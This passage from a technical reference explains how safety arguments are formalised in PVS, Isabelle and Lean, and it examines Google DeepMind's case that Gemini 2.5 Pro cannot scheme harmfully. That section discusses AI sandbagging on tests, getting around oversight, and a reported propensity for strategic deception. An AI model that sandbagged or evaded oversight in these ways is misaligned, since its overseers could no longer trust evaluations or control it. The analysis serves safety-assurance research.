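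Rushby considered another definition of `allhazards`, which starts from all potential hazards and selects the real ones with a predicate `ishazard`. It is almost logically equivalent to the one he used, but it implies that an objective list of potential hazards exists, which Rushby denies. Finding hazards takes human judgement, so his encoding hides that work inside one symbol, and a document must justify the symbol's value.

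### Documents as axioms

Documents enter the proof through another uninterpreted predicate, `good_doc`. Each document gets a name, and an axiom states what follows if the document is good:

```
good_doc(approp_claim_doc)  →  appropriate(claim, system, context)
good_doc(hazard_doc)        →  allhazards(claim, system, context) = {H1, H2, H3}
```

Once the reviewers have read and accepted the hazard analysis, they add `good_doc(hazard_doc)` as an axiom, and PVS can derive that there are exactly three hazards. The deduction is trivial, as Rushby admits, but it records that the document exists, what it is meant to establish, and that somebody has judged it adequate. Variants of `good_doc` can keep the developers' approval separate from the reviewers'.

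An approval can cover more than the reviewers intended, because `good_doc(hazard_doc)` doesn't specify what the document is good *for*. In Rushby's encoding, the same approval also implies that H2 is potentially catastrophic. If a developer later adds another axiom that starts with `good_doc(hazard_doc)`, the old approval will cover that one too. A separate approval for each axiom would avoid this.

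### Hazard H2 from start to finish

Two general rules state when a system *s* mitigates a hazard *h*:

```
mitigate(s, h)  ↔  fta(s, h) ≤ max_prob(severity(h))
                   ∧  integrity(s, h) ≥ sil(severity(h))
mitigate(s, h)  →  handles(s, h)
```

`fta(s, h)` is the probability that the fault tree analysis gives for the hazard, and `max_prob` is the highest acceptable probability for a hazard of that severity. `integrity` rates how strictly the developers built the software, and `sil` is the lowest acceptable rating. For H2, the proof goes as follows:

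| Step | Formula | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | severity(H2) = catastrophic | approval of the hazard analysis |
| 2 | max_prob(severity(H2)) = 1/1,000,000 | step 1 and the yearly limit for catastrophic hazards |
| 3 | sil(severity(H2)) = 5 | step 1 and the integrity level for catastrophic hazards |
| 4 | fta(system, H2) ≤ 1/1,000,000 | approval of the fault tree analysis |
| 5 | integrity(system, H2) = 5 | approval of the integrity document |
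| 6 | mitigate(system, H2) | steps 2 to 5 |
| 7 | handles(system, H2) | step 6 and the second rule |

If the fault tree analysis established only a limit of 1 in 100,000, PVS would stop at step 6 because it couldn't prove an inequality. The same would happen if the software reached only level 4. A human reader could easily miss such a mismatch if the limit is in one chapter and the analysis in another.

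### What PVS returns

Users can type the encoding into PVS almost as it stands, and PVS checks it in seconds. The proof itself is not very interesting, but PVS, like Lean, can also list the axioms that the proof used. For a fuller version of the example, Rushby reports that the list contains:

- the rules of argument (go through the hazards one by one, and eliminate or mitigate each);
- the probability limits and integrity levels for each severity;
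- the approvals, which cover the choice of claim, the list of hazards and their severity, the elimination of H1, the probabilities of H2 and H3, and the integrity of the software.

Reviewers can use this list to plan their work. They can also use it to find evidence that the argument doesn't rely on. If a chapter of test results supports an axiom that isn't on the list, either the argument doesn't need the chapter or someone forgot to connect the two.

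Rushby also wants reviewers to run "what if" experiments. For instance, they could withdraw their approval of the H3 analysis and see which conclusions no longer follow. If an assumption about operating conditions is written as a formula, engineers can generate a monitor from it that checks the assumption while the system runs.

### What PVS knows about `safe`

The predicate `safe` occurs in only one axiom, to the right of the arrow. As in the small safety case, the proof would still work if any other predicate replaced it, so PVS checks how the parts of the case fit together, and its check gives no evidence about hazards in the world.

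Suppose that a cable duct in the control system can catch fire and that nobody thought of this. There are then four hazards, so the axiom that lists three is false, but PVS still accepts the proof. The fewer hazards the analysts find, the easier the proof becomes. If they found none, "the system handles every hazard" would be vacuously true, and PVS could derive `safe` as soon as the reviewers had approved the hazard analysis and the choice of claim.

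Now suppose that the system kills somebody. An engineer could add this fact as an axiom, and PVS would still prove `safe` without finding a contradiction, because no axiom connects `safe` with harm. Nor does any axiom connect `fta` with how often H2 actually happens, so the one-in-a-million check only compares two numbers on paper. An author could give `safe` more content by adding an axiom such as this one, where `rate` stands for the true yearly probability:

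```
safe(claim, system, context)  →  rate(system, H2) ≤ 1/1,000,000
```

The case now makes a prediction that operating experience could contradict. If H2 happened three times in the first year and the engineers recorded that its rate must be above the limit, PVS could derive `False`, and somebody would have to give up a premise. `rate` is itself an uninterpreted symbol, so people still have to connect it with events.

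The main axiom also fails the strict test for begging the question that Rushby proposed ten years later. The other premises prove everything to the left of its arrow, so once we accept them, the axiom is equivalent to the conclusion. Stating the axiom as a general rule about every system, an option Rushby suggests, would make it pass, because such a rule doesn't follow from the safety of one system. Either version needs support from engineering experience.

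A close reading of the axiom also shows that it sets no limit on the number of hazards. A system with a thousand independent catastrophic hazards, each with the maximum allowed probability of one in a million per year, would count as safe, even though its chance of a catastrophe would be about one in a thousand per year. PVS can do the arithmetic, but only if someone notices the gap and adds a premise about the total risk.

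### English claims linked to proofs

Rushby's encoding represents the formal verification that eliminates H1 only by a document that reviewers approve. In *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020) put the verification and the safety argument in the same file. Their tool extends Isabelle with the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a standard that unifies GSN, CAE and other notations. They argue that nobody can fully formalize an assurance case, because people have to judge whether a formal model matches the real system.

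An author writes commands such as `Claim`, `Inference` and `Evidence`, with a description in English. The English can contain links to definitions, theorems and other claims. In simplified notation, with links in braces, part of a case might look like this:

```
Claim      Meets_R1    "The station meets {requirement 1}."
Claim      Verified    "{formula F1} holds whenever {the invariants} do."
Inference  Step        from {Verified} to {Meets_R1}
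Evidence   Proof_R1    from {theorem F1_proof} to {Verified}
```

As the author types, Isabelle checks that each link leads to something that exists and is of the right kind. For example, an inference has to connect claims, and evidence has to connect an artefact, such as a proof or a test report, to a claim. Isabelle does not translate the sentences into logic. If somebody changes the model and a proof no longer works, errors appear wherever the case relies on that proof. This is an advantage over a safety case that cites verification results in a separate report, which can go out of date without anyone noticing.

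### The Tokeneer door

Foster and colleagues tried the tool on Tokeneer, a station that controls the door to a secure area. A user inserts a card with several certificates, the station checks them and usually takes a fingerprint, and the door unlocks once the user has removed the card. The companies Praxis High Integrity Systems and SPRE developed the station in the early 2000s, and it has become a standard benchmark for formal methods. Its documentation sets out six security requirements and a semi-formal argument that the specification meets them.

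Foster and colleagues rebuilt the specification in Isabelle, with 60 state variables, 38 main operations and 30 invariants (conditions that every operation must preserve).

| Requirement, in short | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. The latch opens only for a user with valid credentials or on a guard's authority | proved |
| 2. It opens automatically only at or near the user's permitted hours | not proved |
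| 3. An alarm sounds whenever the door is insecure | proved |
| 4. The station loses no audit data without raising an alarm | left for later |
| 5. Certain audit records always come before others | left for later |
| 6. Settings and the floppy disk change only while an administrator is logged on | proved |

The proof of requirement 1 works backwards from an open latch. Only two operations can unlock a locked door, one for users and one for guards. The user operation requires only that the station is waiting for the user to remove the card and that the card is gone. It does not check for a fingerprint, so to finish the proof, Foster and colleagues needed an invariant that the station reaches the waiting state only with a valid fingerprint or an authorization certificate. The original specification had no such invariant. They also needed an invariant that an administrator's role matches the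 role on the card, which appears to be missing from the original too.

Finding these invariants was much like finding the unstated premises in Lowe's argument, except that Foster and colleagues didn't have to assume the invariants. They proved that all 32 operations preserve them. The original developers knew that some invariants were missing, but thought that adding them would take a lot of time and add little assurance.

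Requirement 2 failed because the original formula concerns an operation during which the station's internal clock doesn't advance, so a condition on the time can hold trivially. A meaningful proof would have to include the operation that updates the clock.

Isabelle can't check whether the formulas are faithful to the requirements. For requirement 1, the assurance case includes a claim that the formula is faithful, but labels it `assumed`, which leaves it to human review. This assumption is substantial, because the formulas don't always match the wording of the requirements. Requirement 3 requires an alarm "whenever" the door is insecure, while its formula requires one when the latch is locked, the door is open and a timeout has passed. Requirement 6 refers to an administrator who is logged on, while its formula refers to an administrator's card in the reader. Both translations may be reasonable.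 The proofs also apply to the specification, not to the program that would operate the door.

Isabelle doesn't check the reasoning between the English claims either, and the published script seems to contain an inference that runs backwards. In the accompanying diagram, the verified formula supports the claim that the station meets requirement 1. In the script, the claim about the station seems to support the claim about the formula. Isabelle reports no error, because an inference may connect any two claims that exist. Foster and colleagues list "consistency" among the tool's guarantees, but this means that the parts of the document fit together, not that all the claims can be true. Isabelle would accept the claim "The door is never locked" if an author added it.

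### Checking one step in Lean

The Toronto group's tool, ForeMoSt, checks the reasoning that Isabelle/SACM leaves to people. It uses Lean to test whether a GSN strategy, the step that splits a claim into subclaims, is *deductive*, meaning that the subclaims together imply the claim. *Just Enough Formality in Assurance Argument Structures* (Viger, Salay and colleagues, 2020) introduced the underlying method, which requires claims to have the form "every x in the set X has the property P". A strategy can then split either the property or the set.

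Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, use a vending machine as their example. The engineer draws the machine as a *labelled transition system*, a diagram of states with arrows for actions such as paying, serving and restarting. X is the set of all possible runs through the diagram. The claim is that on every run, payment comes before any restart. One way to split it is:

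1. Payment comes before any serving.
2. Serving comes before any restart.

This works because "comes before" is transitive, which is one of the lemmas that Murphy and colleagues proved in Lean. The following is a simplified version, in which `t` counts the steps of a single run and `Pay t` means that somebody pays at step `t`:

```
def Precedes (P Q : Nat → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, Q t → ∃ s, s < t ∧ P s

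theorem split (Pay Serve Restart : Nat → Prop)
    (sub1 : Precedes Pay Serve)
    (sub2 : Precedes Serve Restart) :
    Precedes Pay Restart := by
  intro t restarted
  obtain ⟨s, s_before_t, served⟩ := sub2 t restarted
  obtain ⟨r, r_before_s, paid⟩ := sub1 s served
  exact ⟨r, Nat.lt_trans r_before_s s_before_t, paid⟩
```

Suppose the machine restarts at step t. The second subclaim implies that it served something at an earlier step s, and the first implies that somebody paid at a still earlier step r. Since r is before s and s is before t, payment came before the restart.

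Engineers choose properties from a catalogue of about 30 patterns, such as "P precedes Q", and the tool writes the Lean statement and searches a database of lemmas for a proof. It returns a complete or partial proof script. A partial script doesn't mean the strategy is wrong, since the database may lack the right lemma.

Another lemma from the same slides shows why such checks are useful. An engineer might support the claim "payment comes before any serving" with the subclaim "nothing is served before payment". These differ when nobody pays, although they sound the same in English. Under the usual reading of the "before" pattern, any claim about what happens before payment is automatically true on a run without a payment. The subclaim would therefore be true even if the machine gave away drinks, which would make the main claim false. To rule this out, the lemma also requires that somebody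 pays at some point in the run. An engineer who leaves out this condition can't complete the proof.

Splitting the set needs a condition too. If S is the set that the claim is about and the subclaims cover the parts X₁ to Xₙ, every member of S has to be in at least one part:

S ⊆ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

If an engineer splits a car's speeds into "below 50 km/h" and "above 50 km/h", the parts leave out exactly 50 km/h, and Lean would not accept a proof that they cover every speed. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition as stated above. *PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group, reverses it, so that the parts have to lie inside S. A strategy with no parts would then meet the condition but prove nothing. This mistake is easy to make and to overlook in print, but nobody could prove the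 strategy valid in Lean from the reversed condition, because that condition doesn't ensure that the parts cover S.

Rushby's control system has the same pattern, with S as the set of all hazards and one part for each of H1, H2 and H3. ForeMoSt requires a proof that the parts cover S, whereas Rushby's encoding relies on an approved document for this. A proof is possible when S is a set of speeds or model states, because coverage is then a mathematical question. No such proof is available for the hazards of a real system, so the argument still has to rely on the document.

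ForeMoSt's developers evaluated it on case studies from the literature. They used it to check and extend published assurance cases, to support cases for systems with large models, and to handle more than one type of model. Their formalization of systems made of several components makes simplifying assumptions, for instance that time passes in discrete steps. The case studies show that the method can be applied to realistic examples, but they don't measure how many mistakes it would prevent in ordinary practice or whether that would justify the effort.

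### From single steps to whole trees

*PLACIDUS* extends the approach to the whole tree. It defines GSN diagrams as a data type in Lean, with a predicate `deductive` that is true of a tree if every strategy in it is deductive. Evidence for a goal has to be a proof of that goal, so a test report counts only if someone turns it into an axiom. The group used these methods to write a partial safety case for a family of medical devices with different combinations of features.

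In one of the group's smaller examples, the claim is that a system eventually reaches a safe state after any alarm. A *model checker*, a program that explores the possible runs of a model, tests this as the formula "always (Alarm → eventually Safe)". `Safe` has more content here than in Rushby's encoding because we can look up which states of the model have that label, but a person still chose those states.

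The 2024 version of this example includes a subgoal that the model represents the system, but leaves it undeveloped. The 2025 version doesn't need that subgoal because its top claim is about the model itself. This makes the argument tidier, but anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about the real system still has to show that the model represents it.

### How much each method formalizes

| | Rushby's PVS encoding | Isabelle/SACM | ForeMoSt |
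|---|---|---|---|
| Input | axioms for the argument, and approvals of documents | English claims with links to a formal model and its theorems | a model of the system, a claim and a proposed split |
| The main claim is | an uninterpreted predicate | an English sentence | a property of everything in a set, such as all runs of a model |
| The machine checks | that the claim follows from the axioms | the links, and the proofs of the theorems | that the subclaims imply the claim |
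| Output | a proof and the axioms it used | a document without errors, or the place where a link broke | a complete or partial Lean proof |
| People check | the axioms and the documents | the steps between claims, and the translation | the subclaims, and whether the model fits the system |

Rushby formalizes a whole argument but includes almost no formulas about the system. Isabelle/SACM can hold a detailed formal model, as it does for Tokeneer, but leaves the surrounding argument in English. ForeMoSt formalizes both the argument step and the model, but only for claims about the model.

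A safety case for AI would probably need to combine more than one of these methods. The software around an AI model, such as access controls and logging, resembles the Tokeneer door, so engineers could specify it and prove things about it. But nobody has a description of a large language model's behaviour comparable to the vending machine's diagram of a few states and labelled arrows. Claims about what the model would do therefore have to enter the proof as axioms, much like the hazard analysis in Rushby's encoding, and these axioms hold if somebody has read a document and judged it to be good.

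## A worked example: Google DeepMind's case that a model could not cause severe harm

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case that uses claims about a language model as premises of this sort. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, they argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm when the company uses it internally, even if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend.

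The argument is easy to formalize because it has two main premises and Phuong and colleagues drew it as a diagram of English claims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of the argument that took about four person-months. We can therefore compare the faults the reviewers found with those that a few lines of logic expose.

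### Two capabilities and sixteen tests

The case is about *scheming*, which means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. Phuong and colleagues argue that a model would need two capabilities to cause severe harm in this way, situational awareness and stealth. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines *situational awareness* as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is deployed, and *stealth* as the ability to get around basic oversight.

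The safety case sets the bar at "basic" for situational awareness and "top human-level" for stealth. The bar for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. Oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI model under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

The evidence is a set of sixteen tests, five for stealth and eleven for awareness. In one stealth test, the model plays a customer support agent who has to resolve as many tickets as possible. Breaking the company's rules saves time, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalizes them. In one awareness test, a setting in the model's configuration file keeps its answers too short for the task, so the model has to notice the limit and edit the file.

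Gemini 2.5 Pro had 50 attempts at each test. It never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests. Its best result on the other three was 42%, on a test that required it to give itself access to more tools. Its success rate was low on three of the five stealth tests. On the other two it was about 44% and 35%, similar to human performance.

Google used the same reasoning for a later model. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google still concluded that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. It solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests. So Google does rely on this argument in practice, although Barrett and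 colleagues could not tell whether the 2025 safety case played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The argument in Lean

The formulas and code in this section are this reference's own, and Google DeepMind has not endorsed them. Let H stand for "the model causes severe harm", S for "the model has top human-level stealth" and A for "the model has basic situational awareness". Then the argument is:

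```
theorem no_harm (H S A : Prop)
    (needs : H → S ∧ A)
    (lacks : ¬S ∨ ¬A) : ¬H := by
  intro h
  cases lacks with
  | inl noS => exact noS (needs h).1
  | inr noA => exact noA (needs h).2
```

The premise `needs` is that the model can cause severe harm only if it has both capabilities, and `lacks` is that it is missing at least one. The proof supposes that the model can cause severe harm (`intro h`). The model must then have both capabilities by `needs`, which contradicts `lacks` whichever capability is missing.

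Any theorem prover will accept this at once. Lean's list of the axioms the theorem depends on is empty, because the code states the premises as assumptions of the theorem. An author who wants reviewers to see the premises on that list has to declare them with `axiom` instead.

Because of the "or" in `lacks`, the proof requires only that the model lacks stealth or that it lacks awareness. Phuong and colleagues present evidence for both claims, so the argument would still stand if one set of tests turned out to be worthless. Barrett and colleagues object to the "or", partly because they don't believe `needs` and partly because the guidance for CAE diagrams discourages it, since both claims are often necessary for adequate confidence.

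### If one capability is enough

The reviewers think a model with stealth but no awareness could still cause severe harm, because its prompt might contain the information it needs. They also think a model with awareness but no stealth could do so, for instance if the people around it went along with its actions.

If they are right, the most that we can put in place of `needs` is H → (S ∨ A), which requires only one of the two capabilities. The proof then fails, and a model finder returns one of these situations:

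| | H | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth without awareness | true | true | false |
| Awareness without stealth | true | false | true |

In both rows the model has at least one capability and lacks at least one, so the premises are true, and yet it causes severe harm. Of the eight ways to make H, S and A true or false, only these two are countermodels, and they match the reviewers' two objections exactly. Lean can confirm the first row:

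```
example : ∃ H S A : Prop, (H → S ∨ A) ∧ (¬S ∨ ¬A) ∧ H :=
  ⟨True, True, False, fun _ => Or.inl trivial, Or.inr id, trivial⟩
```

To make the argument valid again, the evidence has to exclude both rows, and it must also exclude a model with both capabilities. That leaves only a model with neither, so the second premise becomes ¬S ∧ ¬A:

```
theorem no_harm_either (H S A : Prop)
    (needs : H → S ∨ A)
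    (lacks : ¬S ∧ ¬A) : ¬H :=
  fun h => (needs h).elim lacks.1 lacks.2
```

No weaker claim about S and A is enough. Barrett and colleagues recommend this same change, from "or" to "and". The change makes the case harder to defend because both sets of tests now have to be right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as people on two of the stealth tests. The change also doesn't help if a model can cause severe harm with neither capability.

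### Harm that does not come from scheming

The top claim in the diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the text of the paper, as the reviewers point out, Phuong and colleagues repeatedly limit the argument to severe harm *via scheming*. We can write K for "the model causes severe harm by scheming" and put the premises from the text together with the conclusion from the diagram:

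```
needs        K → (S ∧ A)
lacks        ¬S ∨ ¬A
conclusion   ¬H
```

This argument isn't valid. The premises prove ¬K, but they don't prove ¬H. In a countermodel, H is true and the other three propositions are false, as when an AI model with neither capability breaks something important by mistake. The missing premise is H → K, meaning that any severe harm the model causes comes from scheming.

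Google DeepMind could either narrow the conclusion to ¬K, which the premises do support, or defend the missing premise. It seems to have had a defence in mind. The reviewers understood that the broad wording was deliberate, because oversight was supposed to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On this view, harm by accident or by clumsy sabotage would be noticed and stopped in time.

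The diagram does contain such a claim about people: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." In response, the reviewers cite two accidents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

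One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a model "cannot" cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike outage is one. Phuong and colleagues never define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold, which for financial harm is a loss of more than $1 billion from a single incident. The outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Knight Capital is a weaker counterexample because its loss was less than half the threshold.

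However, neither company was sabotaged, and the paragraph the diagram is based on is about sabotage. The CrowdStrike outage refutes the claim as worded and shows that oversight does not reliably catch severe accidents. Phuong and colleagues' premise about stealth depends on oversight stopping most saboteurs, and the outage does not settle whether it does.

Turning this claim into a formula also brings out an exception that the diagram omits. According to the text, oversight stops *all but the most skilled* humans. According to the diagram, it stops humans, with no exception. If that were true, even the stealthiest employee could not cause severe harm, and neither could a similar AI model that was merely as stealthy and under the same oversight. There would then be no reason to worry about a model with top human-level stealth. The formula should read:

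∀x (overseen human(x) ∧ ¬top stealth(x) → ¬causes severe harm(x))

The narrower conclusion, ¬K, has its own gap. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google describes the two capabilities as necessary for severe harm through three threats: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. Google calls these the three threats it expects to be important, which is weaker than claiming there are no others. To derive ¬K from premises about these threats, an author would have to add the premise that every route from scheming to severe harm goes through one of them. This premise has the same role as the assumption in the GSN example that the list of hazards is complete.

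### What "could not" covers

So far H has meant that the model *causes* severe harm, but the claim is that it *could not*. In modal logic that is ¬◇H, that there is no accessible world in which the model causes severe harm. The premises may all be true today and this conclusion still be false:

| World | H | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| w, today | false | false | false |
| v, after an update | true | true | true |

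Suppose v is accessible from w. The model lacks both capabilities at w, so `lacks` is true there. Severe harm occurs only at v, where the model has both capabilities, so `needs` is true at both worlds. But severe harm is possible at w, because v is accessible from it.

What is missing is that the model lacks a capability at *every* accessible world, □(¬S ∨ ¬A). With that premise, and with `needs` also holding at every accessible world, the proof is the same as before and requires no condition on access:

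```
theorem could_not (W : Type) (R : W → W → Prop)
    (H S A : W → Prop) (w : W)
    (needs : ∀ v, R w v → H v → S v ∧ A v)
    (lacks : ∀ v, R w v → ¬S v ∨ ¬A v) :
    ¬ ∃ v, R w v ∧ H v := by
  intro harm
  obtain ⟨v, wv, h⟩ := harm
  cases lacks v wv with
  | inl noS => exact noS (needs v wv h).1
  | inr noA => exact noA (needs v wv h).2
```

The argument now depends on which worlds R includes. Phuong and colleagues meant their case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. Google also sets alert thresholds, which should warn it if a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. These thresholds are an attempt to support □(¬S ∨ ¬A) for a limited period.

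Barrett and colleagues find this hard to rely on, because the company spends that period trying to improve its models. Planning, creativity and an understanding of what other people think make a product more useful, but they also make a model better at stealth. Situational awareness is useful to any agent. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro did about as well on the tests as the Gemini 2.5 models, which supports its case at least for a while, although there were notable gains on two of the situational awareness tests.

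Google has a plan for when □(¬S ∨ ¬A) stops being true. Under its 2026 framework, a model with enough of both capabilities gets periodic assessments that can take account of how inclined the model is to misbehave and how good the company's defences are. If the risk from internal use is too high, Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The argument then no longer relies on the model being unable to cause harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the risk of losing control of the model more broadly and includes a section on the assessment's key assumptions.

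The words "even if it was misaligned" are also easy to formalise wrongly. A beginner might write M → ¬H, with M for "the model is misaligned". If the model is well aligned, M is false and the formula is true, however dangerous a misaligned version would be. The claim is about what would happen if the model were misaligned, whether or not it is, so the formula needs a □ in front, and R has to include worlds where the model is misaligned. The reviewers call this part of the claim untestable. A developer could at least test models it had deliberately trained to misbehave, but someone would then have to argue that an accidentally misaligned model would resemble them.

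### Does the argument beg the question?

The premise `needs` fails Rushby's strict test. Once we accept `lacks`, S ∧ A is false, so H → (S ∧ A) amounts to "if H, then something false", which is equivalent to the conclusion, ¬H.

Any argument of the form "harm requires X, the model lacks X, so no harm" fails in the same way, and many of these arguments are good, so the failure is little evidence against Google DeepMind's. As with the control system in PVS, the premise passes if it is a general rule, for example that *every* model that causes severe harm has both capabilities. The fact that Gemini 2.5 Pro causes no severe harm doesn't imply this rule, since some other model might cause severe harm without stealth. Phuong and colleagues wrote their diagram about "AI model X", which suggests that they meant a general rule.

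The other premise, `lacks`, passes the strict test. A model could have both capabilities and never cause severe harm, so ¬H does not imply ¬S ∨ ¬A.

For the weak test, the plausible further premise would have to be (S ∧ A) → H, that a model with both capabilities causes severe harm. This is far too strong if H means that harm actually happens, but more plausible if H means that the model *could* cause harm. For anyone who accepts the premise, `lacks` and the conclusion are equivalent. Google makes a weaker claim, defining the level at which it becomes concerned as enough awareness and stealth that, without additional safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

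That definition also makes it circular to argue that a model is safe because it is below this level. Being below the level more or less means that the model's stealth and awareness are low enough for us to rule out the harm. The reasons for believing either the premise or the conclusion are in the test results.

The most serious circle is in the tests themselves. *Sandbagging* means doing badly on a test on purpose, and a model that knows it is being tested might do this to hide what it can do. Let F stand for "the model fails the awareness tests" and D for "the model is sandbagging":

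```
1.  F
2.  F ∧ ¬D → ¬A      failure without sandbagging shows lack of awareness
3.  ¬A → ¬D          a model without awareness does not sandbag
4.  ¬D
C.  ¬A
```

The conclusion follows from premises 1, 2 and 4. But given premises 1 to 3, premise 4 is equivalent to the conclusion, so it strictly begs the question. If we remove premise 4, the model finder returns a counterexample in which an aware model fails the tests on purpose.

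This time the strict test has exposed an important problem, which the reviewers also describe: the safety case "assumes the very capability absence it is trying to demonstrate". Phuong and colleagues acknowledge sandbagging as a limitation, but according to the reviewers they offer no argument for ruling it out. The tests can't establish that the model lacks the awareness needed to sandbag if that lack is the only reason to believe it wasn't sandbagging.

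Independent evidence would remove the circularity. The reviewers mention techniques for drawing out hidden capabilities and for examining a model's internal states. Even with such evidence, the strict test would still flag premise 4.

### Twenty defeaters

Six people did the external review, each working about one day a week for three months. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers look for *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step. For the part they call "logical validity", two of the six each reviewed one branch of the argument and then criticized the other's work.

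The resulting list has 20 defeaters, 10 of which Google DeepMind had already noted. The list's title is a little misleading, because the core argument is valid, as Lean confirms, and most of the defeaters are doubts about whether its premises are true.

Some of these doubts would also come out of an attempt to formalize the argument. The following sorting is again this reference's own:

| What brings the defeater out | Defeaters | Of these, already noted by Google DeepMind |
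|---|---|---|
| A countermodel | 7 | 3 |
| The need to define a term | 5 | 2 |
| Only knowledge of the tests, the oversight or the literature | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 10 |

**Countermodels.** We can get the first group by splitting the argument into its smallest premises, removing one at a time, and using the model finder to search for what could then go wrong.

| Premise removed | Situation returned | Matching defeaters |
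|---|---|---|
| Severe harm comes only from scheming | severe harm without scheming | The top claim is broader than the argument. |
| Scheming that causes severe harm requires awareness | severe harm with stealth but no awareness | The prompt supplies the information. The model's surroundings supply information or access. |
| Scheming that causes severe harm requires stealth | severe harm with awareness but no stealth | People cooperate or relax their oversight. The model has some other superhuman skill. It acts too fast for people. It has more opportunities than a person would. |

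Three countermodels cover seven defeaters because the formulas have no symbols for speed, skill or opportunity. The model finder shows that harm without stealth is logically possible, but a person has to work out how it could happen and whether that is realistic. Removing `lacks` instead gives a countermodel in which the AI has both capabilities and causes severe harm, which is unsurprising and doesn't show what might be wrong with the tests.

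**Terms.** Two of the five defeaters in the second group concern what S and A are properties *of*. The tests mainly examined the model by itself. In use, the model is part of a larger system that includes its prompt, its tools, a memory and the software that strings its actions together, and the reviewers argue that this system can be stealthier and better informed than the model alone. Lean makes the author choose as soon as the letters become predicates:

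```
needs     : CausesHarm system → Stealth system ∧ Aware system
lacks     : ¬Stealth model ∨ ¬Aware model
```

These two premises no longer prove that the system causes no harm. The proof also needs two bridging premises, both of which the reviewers doubt: that a stealthy system must contain a stealthy model, and that an aware system must contain an aware model.

Two more defeaters concern the phrase "default oversight", which covers the oversight of both employees and AI models. If each has its own symbol, the argument needs the premise that models are overseen at least as strongly as employees. Their oversight might be weaker, since models produce a lot of code for people to check and a company has economic reasons to limit checking. The last of the five defeaters concerns the word "fails". Defining it requires writing down a pass rate, which makes it obvious that the number was a choice.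 Phuong and colleagues call their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

A prover doesn't force anyone to define terms, though, so "severe harm" could stay undefined. The need to define it arises when an author tries to connect the letters to evidence or reuse the argument elsewhere. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a robotics company that wants to use an AI agent to write code for its products and considers using the DeepMind case as a component of its own safety case. The company would have to replace "deployment Y" with a factory supplier whose oversight is quite different from Google's.

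**Evidence.** No prover would find the remaining eight. They are as follows:

- The stealth tests may be too hard or too specific.
- The awareness tests may be too hard or too specific.
- The awareness tests cover a narrow range of behaviour.
- Sandbagging or poor testing methods may explain the stealth results.
- The same may be true of the awareness results.
- There are very few human baselines, and they are noisy.
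- Nobody has shown how well the oversight works in practice.
- The experts cited do not agree on how much awareness severe harm requires.

To find the third of these, the reviewers had to look at what the model does in the awareness tests. Nine of the eleven test whether it notices that it has to change a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three different tests. To find the last one, they had to read the sources. Phuong and colleagues cite two for the claim that scheming requires awareness. These support the idea that scheming takes some awareness, but they don't establish that "basic" awareness is the right minimum. One of them also discusses ways for AI training to go wrong that involve no awareness.

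Some of these placements are debatable. Adding symbols for test results, as in the argument about sandbagging, lets a model finder return a case in which a capable model fails its tests. The two defeaters about sandbagging could therefore move to the first group.

Of the ten defeaters that Google DeepMind had not noted, seven are in the first two groups. This suggests that formalizing the argument might have helped most where Google DeepMind had missed something. The evidence is weak, because it is easy to find the right countermodel after reading a list of what the reviewers found. A fair test would have somebody formalize a safety case before seeing any review of it. Writing the formulas certainly takes less work than the reviewers' four person-months. But the reviewers produced much more than this list, including their own definition of severe harm and a model of the deployed system, and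 somebody would have to supply both for a formalization.

The reviewers also judged how strongly the test results support the claims that the Lean proof assumes. They rated the stealth results as moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth *on these tasks*, but weak support for the claim that it lacks the kind of stealth that would matter in real use. They rated the awareness results the same way. In the Lean proof, `lacks` expresses the second, stronger kind of claim, which must be either true or false.

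## Uncertain evidence, exceptions and the case against formal safety arguments

A Lean proof takes every premise as true, so it has no place for ratings such as "moderate" or "weak" support. Some safety engineers conclude that formal logic is the wrong tool for arguments that rest on uncertain evidence. Patrick Graydon made the fullest case for this view in his 2015 paper *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution In Search of a Problem?*

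### Where the doubt goes

According to Graydon, most safety arguments contain reasoning like this:

1. The engineers searched for hazards adequately.
2. They manage every hazard they found.
3. Therefore, they manage every hazard.

This argument is *inductive*, meaning that the premises make the conclusion likely but new evidence could still refute it. An accident from a hazard that nobody found would do so. We can make the argument deductive by changing the first premise to "the engineers found every hazard", and Lean then accepts it:

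```
theorem all_managed (Hazard : Type) (Found Managed : Hazard → Prop)
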